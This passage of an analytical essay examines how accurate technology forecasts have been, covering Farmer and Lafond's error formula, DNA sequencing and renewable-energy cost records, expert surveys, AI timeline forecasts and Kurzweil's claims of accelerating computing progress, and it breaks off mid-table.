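The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In practice, a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it, a pattern called *autocorrelation*. Farmer and Lafond model this by carrying a fraction θ of each shock into the next year. Shocks then cancel out less often, so forecast errors are larger. With θ at 0.63, the value that best matched their data, the expected squared error is about twice what it would be if shocks were independent.

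### Testing the error formula

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They forecast costs from every possible starting year to every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead, using only five yearly changes for each forecast. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to score.

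Forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts when it includes autocorrelation, and large and small errors occurred about as often as the model implied. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there is little data for that range.

Longer records also gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the range that most of the comparison covered. This is perhaps the best evidence that forecasters can extend trends. If rates of progress changed so often that old data were misleading about the present, adding older years would have made the forecasts worse.

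The test is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to make the model's errors as large as the real ones. When they instead estimated θ from the individual cost series, the average was only about 0.25, and the model with that value failed their test. The test still provides some evidence, since a single value of θ had to fit the errors at twenty different forecast horizons and could easily have failed to.

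The other reason is that the long-range evidence comes from very few technologies. Judging by the lengths of the series, only nine of the 53 can test a forecast 20 years ahead. Those nine allow 121 forecasts at exactly that distance, 54 of them for American milk. Farmer and Lafond report that weighting every technology equally does not qualitatively change their results, but at 20 years the equally weighted results would still rest on only nine technologies.

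"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" shows how large the errors of a trend forecast usually are, but not that they are small. From 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices, which fell by about 10% a year on average, it forecast that prices would probably keep falling at that rate, but gave a 5% chance that a panel in 2030 would cost at least as much as in 2013.

Their Oxford group has continued this work, and Lafond (2025) reviews a decade of it in *Forecasting technological progress*. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) extend the approach from costs to how widely a technology spreads, using curves that eventually level off. They give a 90% chance that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, a 16-fold range (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours).

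In 2015, Farmer and Lafond remarked that simply extending solar's growth would bring it to 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Wagenvoort and colleagues estimate that the world now consumes about 85 petawatt-hours of useful energy, a fifth of which is 17 petawatt-hours. Depending on how one counts energy, the simple extrapolation for 2027 is therefore close to the low end of the newer forecast for 2050.

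### Turning a cost error into a date error

People who argue about milestones want to know how many years off a forecast might be. This is roughly the error in the logarithm of cost divided by the size of the drift, which is the average yearly change in that logarithm. If a technology's cost halves each year and the cost forecast is wrong by a factor of four, it is about two years early or late.

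DNA sequencing, the reading of the chemical letters in a genome, is the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection. Their data cover 12 yearly changes, from 2001 to 2013, with a drift of −0.84 and a yearly noise of 0.83. Over ten years, the drift adds up to −8.4, a fall in cost by a factor of about 4,400. In the error formula, the last bracket is 10 + 100/12, or 18.3, and the fraction before it is 11/9. Multiplying these by 0.83² and taking the square root gives an error of 3.9, which corresponds to a factor of about 50 in cost. Dividing 3.9 by the yearly drift of 0.84 shows that this error equals 4.7 years of progress at the average rate.

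An error of a factor of 50 is the same here as an error of 4.7 years, although it sounds much worse. The table repeats the calculation for three other technologies, using the values Farmer and Lafond report and leaving out autocorrelation.

| Technology | Drift μ | Noise K | Central forecast: fall in cost over 10 years | Typical cost error at 10 years | Typical date error at 10 years | Typical date error at 25 years |
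|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 150-fold | factor of 2.4 | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | factor of 50 | 4.7 years | 9.6 years |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | factor of 1.7 | 5.6 years | 10 years |
| Aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2-fold | factor of 1.3 | about 15 years | about 26 years |

When a price changes slowly, forecasters can predict it well but can't predict when it will reach a given level, because a small error in price corresponds to many years of change. For example, they can forecast the price of aluminium ten years ahead to within about a third, but not the year in which it will have fallen by a fifth. DNA sequencing costs are much noisier than solar costs, but forecasts of when they will reach a given level have similar errors because sequencing also improves much faster. Farmer and Lafond found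 that noise generally rises with the rate of improvement, though they knew of no reason to expect this in advance.

Autocorrelation makes the date errors larger. For sequencing, a θ of 0.63 raises them to about 6 years when the target is ten years away and about 13 when it is 25 years away, though the formula is only approximate for so short a record. Dividing by μ is also an approximation, because it treats the drift as known. If the true drift is close to zero, the cost may never reach the target, so real date errors are larger on the late side than on the early side.

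Even so, 13 years is small compared with the 75 years between Kurzweil's forecast and the laureate's. Trend data could have distinguished between the two forecasts if there had been a metric as well recorded as sequencing costs, with an agreed target value.

### What happened to sequencing costs

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government agency, collected sequencing costs from the laboratories it funded. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives these costs from September 2001, when sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million, to May 2022. Farmer and Lafond's sequencing data stop in October 2013, when the cost was $5,096, so the later figures provide a fair test of the trend.

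| Date | Forecast from October 2013 | Recorded cost | Recorded cost divided by forecast | Typical error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | $2,200 | $5,731 | 2.6 | factor of 2.6 |
| October 2015 | $950 | $1,245 | 1.3 | factor of 4.1 |
| November 2017 | $165 | about $1,800 | 11 | factor of 8.6 |
| November 2019 | $31 | about $700 | 23 | factor of 16 |
| May 2022 | $4 | about $525 | 140 | factor of 34 |

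The per-genome column printed by Wetterstrand and LoTempio repeats two entries in 2016, and its values from then on seem to appear three rows too late. The 2017 and 2019 figures above therefore come from their cost per million bases, and the last figure comes from DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. The costs are not adjusted for inflation, according to Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, but adjusting them would narrow the gaps only a little.

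Costs stayed close to the forecast for two years, then almost stopped falling for several years. By 2022, a genome cost about 140 times as much as forecast. The miss looks much smaller when measured in years. Under the forecast, the cost would have reached $525 in mid-2016. Single readings first fell to about that level in late 2020, so sequencing was four to six years late. By the formula, this was an ordinary miss, about 1.4 times the typical error, or about equal to it when autocorrelation is included.

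NHGRI's series ends in 2022. In 2024, Complete Genomics published *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs*, whose full title includes the phrase "sub-$100 genome". The company sells sequencing equipment, and its figure may not cover the same costs as NHGRI's. Even if it does, $100 is nearly 200 times the forecast for 2024, about 54 cents.

The slowdown began before the forecast's starting date. Sequencing became about 12% more expensive between April and October 2012, and Grant reported at the time, in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows*, that prices had been levelling off. But the random-walk forecast gives every year in its window the same weight, so the years of rapid price decline after 2007 still dominated the average in 2013.

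A forecast made in October 2007 would have been wrong in the opposite direction. The series then had six yearly changes, with a drift of −0.43 and noise of 0.18. Extending that trend gives a cost of about $540,000 per genome in October 2013, with a typical error of a factof 2.2. The actual cost was $5,096, about a hundredth of the forecast, and the 2007 trend would not have reached that level until 2024, eleven years later.

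The cost of sequencing a genome fell more than 900-fold between October 2007 and October 2011, as the machinery changed. According to NHGRI, the figures from January 2008 onward come from "second-generation" machines, which replaced the method laboratories had used since the Human Genome Project.

The size of the break also depends on the metric. In the six months after October 2007, the cost of reading a million bases fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26, while the cost of a genome fell by a factor of only five. The new machines read DNA in much shorter pieces, so NHGRI assumed that they would have to read each part of the genome 30 times instead of six. For most of the period, the cost per genome is calculated from assumptions like this one, and the laboratories were usually sequencing something else, such as chickens or sea urchins. The cost per genome also leaves out the work of assembling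 and interpreting the data. Two people could extend "the cost of sequencing" from the same laboratories' accounts and get different dates if one used the cost per base and the other used the cost per genome.

### The genome project at one per cent

In a *Fortune* profile, *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), Kurzweil tells another story about people who doubted the Human Genome Project. Seven years into its 15-year schedule, only 1% of the work was done, and critics called the goal impossible. But 1% doubled every year for seven years reaches 100%, so the project was, in his words, "right on schedule".

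Seven doublings turn 1% into 128%, so they are enough to complete a project that is 1% done. At a constant pace, the remaining 99% of the Human Genome Project would have taken almost 700 years. The project finished in 2003, within its schedule.

But the 1%, like the laureate's hundred years, can't be turned into a date without a doubling time. If output doubles every year, the remaining work takes a little under seven years. If it doubles every two years, the work takes more than thirteen, and the project finishes about five years late. Kurzweil told the story after the outcome was known, when it was easy to say which rate was right.

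Better technology was also only part of the reason sequencing output grew. NHGRI's sequencing budget rose from $23.3 million in 1996 to $199.3 million in 2002, doubling about every two years. The cost of a genome fell by 44% between September 2001 and March 2003, the first 18 months of the cost series, a rate that would halve it in a little under two years. If costs had fallen that fast in the late 1990s, cheaper sequencing and bigger budgets together would have doubled output about once a year, as Kurzweil says it did. Roughly half of his exponential growth would then have come from Congress and the institute spending more money.

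Spending can't double every two years for long. NHGRI's sequencing budget peaked in 2002 and had fallen to $60 million by 2020. A forecaster who extended the trend in the project's output beyond 2002 would have been assuming, probably without noticing, that the budget would keep growing too.

### Where the hindcasts do not reach

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their costs were not clearly falling. These included crude oil, petrol, American maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become two or three times more expensive over the decades in their comparison. Dropping them makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but it relies on hindsight, because Farmer and Lafond judged improvement over each full series. A forecaster in the 1960s who expected nuclear power to get cheaper could not have known to exclude it.

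Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of figures on both cost and production, so an invention that failed after three years was left out. Hindcasts of this kind are therefore better evidence about technologies that people kept making than about promising technologies in general. Anyone who applies the error formula to a new technology is assuming that people will keep making it.

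Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear breaks in trend, which they did not remove, so their measured errors already include the effects of such breaks. This is a good answer to sceptics, who often object that trends can break. To sustain the objection, a sceptic needs a reason to think that the next break will be larger than those in the record, or that breaks will become more common.

The answer works better for a collection of technologies than for a single one. In 2007, the record for DNA sequencing was short and had little noise, with no sign of a hundredfold surprise. Even with autocorrelation, the model would have put the chance of a miss that large at roughly one in 500. A few such misses should occur among 53 technologies and thousands of forecasts, so the case does not refute the model. But someone interested in one technology can estimate K only from that technology's noise,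 which can look very small before a break in the trend.

Cost trends also cannot show when a product will first exist. Before anyone has made the first unit, the product has no price and no cumulative production, so neither Moore's law nor Wright's law applies. The new sequencing machines are a small-scale example. They do not appear in the cost series until January 2008, and extending the earlier costs could not have shown when they would arrive. The people running the programme had other information, since NHGRI often collected figures on new machines before the laboratories put them into production, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio.

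## Whether experts forecast too late

The hindcasts so far have tested formulas, but the laureate on Kurzweil's panel was using his own judgement. Kurzweil's third premise is that experts like the laureate forecast too late because they assume today's rate of progress will continue. Whether experts make this assumption and whether they forecast too late need separate tests, because they could be late for some other reason, or could assume a constant rate and still name a date that is too early.

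### Experts and formulas on the same questions

Governments have long wanted to know what clean power will cost and have paid researchers to ask specialists. The usual method is *expert elicitation*, a structured survey in which specialists give a best guess and a range of possible costs. Some of the target dates have now passed, so those forecasts can be compared with actual costs.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares past expert forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. It does the same for forecasts from four formulas, based on Moore's law or Wright's law, run from various starting years in the past. The formulas' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the formulas' medians were closer to it for five of the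 six technologies.

But the formulas also produced forecasts that were too late. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 costs, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part. The formulas extend a constant percentage fall, which isn't linear, so linear thinking can't be the whole reason these forecasts were late.

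Six technologies is also a small sample. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five out of six would be too high about 11% of the time. That figure assumes the errors are independent, but the same climate policies affected several of these technologies, so the evidence is weaker than it implies. Meng and colleagues warn against generalizing from their result, and none of the forecasts they scored extended more than ten years ahead.

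In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 specialists to forecast the cost of wind power (*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, 2016). They asked for a median forecast and a low one, which the specialists thought actual costs had only a 10% chance of falling below. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of electricity from onshore wind farms fell by 28–36%, and from offshore farms by 28–49%, depending on the estimate. Costs fell further than most of the experts had expected even in their low-cost case. Turbines also grew faster than they expected, with typical capacity rising almost halfway to their 2030 forecast in five years.

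Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory led a second survey in 2020, in which 140 experts expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half what experts had forecast in 2015. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) concedes that virtually all forecasts from around 2015 were wrong, including those made by other methods. For onshore wind, extending the historical trend would have given much the same answer as the median expert. For offshore wind, it would have done worse than the median expert, because costs had been rising since 2000 and the trend pointed to further increases. The experts foresaw that offshore costs would start to fall, though not how fast. The survey team has an interest in defending expert elicitation, but the offshore comparison is a fair point in its favour.

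The best-known late forecasts in energy concern solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy policy, publishes scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. In the central scenario of 2010, the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world passed that level around the beginning of 2015. For years afterwards, the agency's central scenarios showed yearly solar installations staying roughly level, while actual installations kept rising. The IEA says these scenarios show the consequences of existing and announced policies and are not forecasts, but many governments and companies have used them as forecasts.

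Most models of energy and the economy have underestimated how fast renewable power would spread and overestimated its cost, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022). Quartz reports that the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir compared a variety of offshore wind forecasts from 2014 with what followed and found that costs had fallen much faster than any of them predicted. Forecasters may still be overestimating costs. In *Clean technology cost projections*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) compiled projections from 114 reports and cite recent studies that still find many of them too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

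### Forecasts of events

The laureate was forecasting an event. Event forecasts are harder to score than price forecasts, because many are too vague to check and the date of an invention is often debatable.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored some 300 technology forecasts and compared nine features that might explain their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to name a date too early as too late, which is direct evidence against Kurzweil's premise.

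In a 2012 follow-up, the team extracted 2,279 forecasts and could verify 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A third study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), covered only forecasts made at least ten years ahead. She took them from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from space technology to population, and could verify 435.

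Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast distance on either side of the predicted date, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. This rule is generous at long range, and Kurzweil's 25-year forecast would still succeed if a self-replicating nanomachine appeared by about 2033.

The table gives her results for the five methods with more than a few forecasts, after she removed 12 forecasts with date errors of more than 23 years.

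| Method | Forecasts | Successful | Events with a known date | Average timing of those events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking experts | 58 | 10 (17%) | 19 (33%) | 6.3 years earlier than forecast |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 40 (31%) | 64 (50%) | 0.8 years earlier |
| Models | 107 | 41 (38%) | 63 (59%) | 1.4 years earlier |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 15 (42%) | 25 (69%) | 0.4 years earlier |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 38 (49%) | 52 (67%) | 0.6 years later |

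The last column for experts shows that events arrived, on average, about six years sooner than the experts expected. This is weaker support for Kurzweil than it appears, because the average includes only events that happened. Another 39 events on the experts' list apparently had not happened when Mullins checked. Almost all the expert forecasts came from 1964 and had dates no later than 2000, so an event still missing in 2018 was at least 18 years overdue. A rough calculation that counts each missing event at this minimum makes the average expert forecast about ten years too early.

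The same problem affects the conclusion that long-range forecasts are early as often as they are late. Mullins had dates for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in her analysis. Most of the others were probably too early, except where the event will never happen and any date would be wrong.

Mullins's comparison of methods is weaker than it looks. All but one of the expert forecasts come from a single document, a 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The quantitative forecasts come from three documents, one of them a United Nations projection of urban and rural population, which is probably easier to forecast than future inventions. Mullins also concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, but she estimates that such a guess would succeed 21% of the time, and the experts succeeded 17% of the time. Her test could only show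 that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show this doesn't mean the method was better.

Mullins's results also conflict with the 2013 study on which method best predicts whether an event will happen. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at this, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, a far smaller share of the events forecast by experts had happened than of those forecast by any of the other four methods.

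Some of the RAND forecasts show how much a forecast's score can depend on who scores it. One was that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. Another was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed they must be misreading forecasts like these.

Open Philanthropy, the American foundation that commissioned her study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* adds that past forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and often had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check. The laureate's remark has both problems. If he had said "a 10% chance within 25 years", the machine's absence in 2026 could at least count towards a score for accuracy.

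### Lists of predictions and famous failures

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. However, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why from their data.

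A list like this can't show that experts forecast too late. Kahn and Wiener gave one deadline for everything, so an innovation counts the same whether it arrived in 1970 or 1999, and the only timing error we can detect is a forecast that was too early. Their omissions might show what they expected to take longer, but omissions can't be scored as predictions.

Forecasts from before the Second World War give a more direct test. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and experts did little or no better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, but they should have been less accurate if experts generally expected too little change.

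Reviews of Kurzweil's predictions have produced conflicting scores. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, they judged more than half to be plainly false. The programmer Dan Luu, using stricter standards, gives him 7%. Luu blames Kurzweil's assumption that exponential progress must continue and his habit of "rounding up" facts in his own favour. These scores come from different lists and rules, so they can't be averaged. But Kurzweil's misses came mostly from expecting things too soon, as with the nanomachine.

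Many specialists have also forecast too early. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In 2022 a laboratory experiment first got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered, and no fusion power station exists. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match forty years later. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

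Nuclear power is a particularly clear case of a forecast that was too optimistic. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is far too small for all electricity, so the forecast almost certainly concerns nuclear plants. It implies a doubling every four and a half years for three decades. The countries concerned had roughly 90,000 megawatts of nuclear power in 2000, about a quarter of the forecast. The forecaster assumed exponential rather than linear growth, but the exponential growth stopped.

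### Forecasts about AI

AI researchers have probably answered more surveys about their field's future than any other specialists. Most of the questions are about milestones that have not been reached, so nobody can score the answers yet. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Language models did most of the drafting for that report, and its human researchers revised it.

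The surveys do show how far opinions have moved. AI Impacts, a research group, repeatedly asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform humans at every task. The median answer moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The median date for the full automation of all jobs moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

If the second survey's answers are closer to the truth, the first survey's were too late. But the respondents may have overreacted to the chatbots released between the two surveys, and only the milestone's arrival can settle whether they did. A single large revision isn't evidence of bias, since good forecasters should change their minds when they get surprising news. Repeated revisions in one direction would be better evidence, because forecasters who notice such a pattern should allow for it in advance. Sarma and colleagues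 report that prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved towards earlier dates. Because these methods share many inputs, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

The survey answers are also fragile. In 2023 the median forecast for automating all jobs was 69 years later than the one for machines that outperform humans at every task. Adopting a technology takes time, but 69 years is a long delay if machines already do every job better. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole revision between 2022 and 2023.

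A few narrower forecasts can be checked against what happened. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, their median date for an AI that could write a good high-school essay was 2026, but language models could arguably do this by 2023. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the median AI specialist gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

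Both groups expected AI progress later than it came, but the specialists were less wrong than the generalists. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's idea of "scientist's pessimism", which implies that specialists would be the more pessimistic group. On the tournament's climate technology questions, participants tended to make the opposite mistake, expecting faster progress than occurred on cheap hydrogen from renewable power and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. This is evidence against a general habit of underestimating technology.

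Some AI forecasters have predicted advances too early. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than humans within a few years. When they later graded its predictions for 2025, they judged that progress had been fast but slower than the scenario predicted. Surveys of a whole profession draw on different forecasters than scenarios written by people who expect rapid change, so whether experts appear to forecast too early or too late depends partly on whose forecasts are checked.

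### Do experts assume a constant rate?

Experiments on ordinary people give some support to Kurzweil's explanation. Suppose someone sees the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and has to guess the value five steps later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. Someone who keeps adding the last difference, 93, gets 613, which is less than 3% of the correct value.

Psychologists call this error *exponential growth bias*. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of this kind by intuition. Often, two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to the participants did not help. Everyday experience with growing quantities did not help either, which suggests that specialists might make the mistake too. But the participants guessed without calculating. An engineer who forecasts a metric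 can plot it on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, and extend the line with a ruler.

A more basic problem with using this bias to explain the energy forecasts is that it would produce the opposite error. The experts were mostly forecasting costs, and they expected costs to fall more slowly than they did, whereas linear thinkers would expect costs to fall too fast. Suppose a solar panel costs $100 and the price falls by $10 in the first year. A linear thinker expects it to fall by another $10 every year and reach zero after ten years. If it instead falls by 10% a year, the panel still costs about $35 after ten years.

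The wind surveys show that experts assumed costs would keep falling at about their long-run rate. Historically, onshore wind costs had fallen by 10–20% with each doubling of total installed capacity, and the median forecast in 2015 was consistent with this. Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 35–46% per doubling, two to four times the old rate. Even after this, the forecasts experts made in 2020 implied a fall of about 13% per doubling in the years to 2035. They started from the new, lower cost but applied the old rate, much as Farmer and Lafond's random walk does.

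The wind experts assumed a constant percentage rate, which allowed for exponential growth but not for an increase in the percentage itself. The biochemists in Kurzweil's genome story made a similar mistake. To do better, the wind experts would have needed a way to know when the rate was about to change, and a trend line doesn't provide one.

The IEA's solar scenarios fit Kurzweil's account much better. The IEA assumed that the world would install roughly the same amount of solar power every year, so its projected total capacity grew linearly while actual capacity was growing exponentially. Even here, linear intuition may not be the cause. The IEA derived installations from government policies, which often had fixed targets and subsidies with end dates. A modeller who assumes that governments will do only what they have announced gets a nearly straight line without misunderstanding exponential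 growth.

### Other reasons for being late

Meng and colleagues think the energy forecasts were too late most likely because government policy, markets and public pressure changed the whole sector. In wind power, for example, many governments stopped paying fixed prices and made developers compete in auctions, which pushed costs down. Interest rates and steel prices also fell. The surveys had asked experts to ignore such general economic changes, so they were not at fault for missing them, but adjusting for these changes removes only a small part of the error.

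If policy is the main explanation, the energy record is weak evidence about other technologies. No government was subsidizing the mass production of nanomachines in 2001, for example. Policy and markets can also push costs up. After 2021, higher interest rates and material prices made offshore wind more expensive again, and developers cancelled several large projects. A study that compared experts' 2015 forecasts for offshore wind with costs in 2023 would probably have found the experts less pessimistic than a study that used 2019 costs.

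Overconfidence makes experts' ranges too narrow, but it doesn't make their forecasts too high or too low. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) points out that past reviews have found that actual costs too often fall outside experts' ranges. In the 2015 wind survey, the most accurate experts had expected lower costs than their colleagues and had also given wider ranges. This suggests that the others made two separate errors, expecting costs that were too high and giving ranges that were too narrow.

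It may help to ask experts about a technology's design instead of asking them to guess its rate of progress. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each unit needs customizing, and researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for similar technologies. When a team led by Sievert tested this method on solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

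Another possible cause is vested interest. People who work in an industry may talk up its prospects to attract money, which would make their forecasts too early. This could explain some of the optimism about fusion and nuclear power, whose supporters depended on public funds. It might also affect leaders of AI companies. Sarma and colleagues report that some of them expect AI that can do most economically valuable work within one to four years. But vested interest doesn't explain the late forecasts for wind. Many of the respondents worked in the industry and still expected costs to fall more slowly than they did, and the type of organization an expert worked for made no detectable difference to accuracy.

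The remaining explanation is selection. People remember forecasts that look foolish afterwards, and they notice different ones depending on what they want to prove. They can cite the genome project to show that experts are timid, or fusion to show that they are gullible. Even careful studies have a similar problem. Researchers can score an energy elicitation only if somebody asked experts about the technology years earlier and then kept recording its cost. That favours technologies such as solar and wind, which governments cared about and which went on to succeed. Event forecasts have a different bias, because futurists list what they expect to see and seldom include what they think won't happen.

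### The direction of error in different fields

Experts don't have one general tendency to be late or early, but the direction is fairly consistent within some fields and periods.

| What experts were forecasting | Usual error | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of solar and wind power, about 2007–2019 | Too late | Good up to ten years ahead, but the technologies are related |
| Computing and communications, 1967–2000 | Small | Ratings of one list, with a single deadline |
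| Other inventions, 1964–2000 | Too early | Two collections, with many vague forecasts |
| Nuclear power and fusion | Too early | Mostly well-known individual failures |
| AI, 1950s and 1960s | Too early | A few famous predictions |
| AI, since 2016 | Too late in surveys, too early in the boldest scenarios | Few scored forecasts, all short-range |

The forecasts that were too late are mostly about products that already existed and were improving quickly, or AI systems whose scores were already rising, while those that were too early are mostly about things nobody had yet made to work. Nobody had built a self-replicating nanomachine when the panel met, so it belonged with the unbuilt inventions in the RAND study, most of which had not appeared decades after their predicted dates. This record gives Kurzweil no reason to shorten the laureate's estimate of a hundred years, but it doesn't make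 that estimate a good one either. Experts were usually wrong about the dates of such inventions, and a few arrived more than twenty years sooner than expected.

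## Whether progress is constant, accelerating or slowing

The wind-power experts of 2015 knew the long-run rate at which costs had fallen, but costs fell sooner than they forecast because that rate changed. Kurzweil's fourth premise is that such rates mostly increase, because technical progress as a whole is speeding up. When he gave the laureate his 25-year answer, he assumed that the rate of progress doubles every ten years.

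As evidence, he offers the computing power that a dollar buys and a history of "paradigm shifts" in biology and technology, which seem to follow each other ever more quickly.

### Computing in the twentieth century

For his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars bought. On a logarithmic scale, his points curved upwards instead of forming a straight line. He fitted this formula to them:

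log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The left side of the formula is a logarithm and the year appears in an exponent on the right, so the growth is double exponential. The formula implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, two years in the late 1950s and 1.2 years in 2000. These figures roughly match the doubling times he quotes, which shrink from three years to one.

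In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested the claim on separate data. They took six metrics for storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century, and kept only the record-setting values. In all six cases, they could reject steady exponential growth in favour of growth with shrinking doubling times, so Kurzweil was right that progress in information technology sped up over the long run.

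The data could not show what kind of acceleration had occurred. Kurzweil's double exponential fitted well, but so did a hyperbola and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a single break. The hyperbola reaches infinity on a finite date, so it must stop fitting before then. If the pair of exponentials is correct, progress sped up once and has been steady since. The economist William Nordhaus found such a break in computing around the Second World War. The fitted curves lie close together for the years with data but, as Nagy and colleagues put it, "diverge wildly" afterwards.

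### Computing since 2001

More than twenty years of further data now exist to test Kurzweil's formula, which implies that the computing power a dollar buys should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, puts the increase since 2005 at about 11,200-fold after inflation. That is a doubling roughly every 1.3 years, which is very fast but slower than the one-year doubling he reported in 2001.

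Kurzweil's 2001 essay presented the trend's upward bend as a discovery. In a 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he instead calls his graph of computing since 1939 "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". That would mean a constant doubling time, about a year and a half on the figures he gives.

In the essay, Kurzweil also predicted that a thousand dollars would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity, around 2023. In the interview he gives 135 billion calculations per second per dollar as the latest figure, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for a thousand dollars. That is about 1/150 of the predicted amount, and closing the gap at the recent pace would take about ten more years. However, the prediction assumed neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than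 ordinary ones, so part of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of calculation.

Other researchers find slower growth than Kurzweil does. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the processors that most AI companies use, from the mid-2000s to 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured the average performance of AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023, weighted by customer spending. An earlier Epoch AI study covered graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021.

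| Period | What the dollar bought | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | Calculations on well-known machines | 3 years | Kurzweil |
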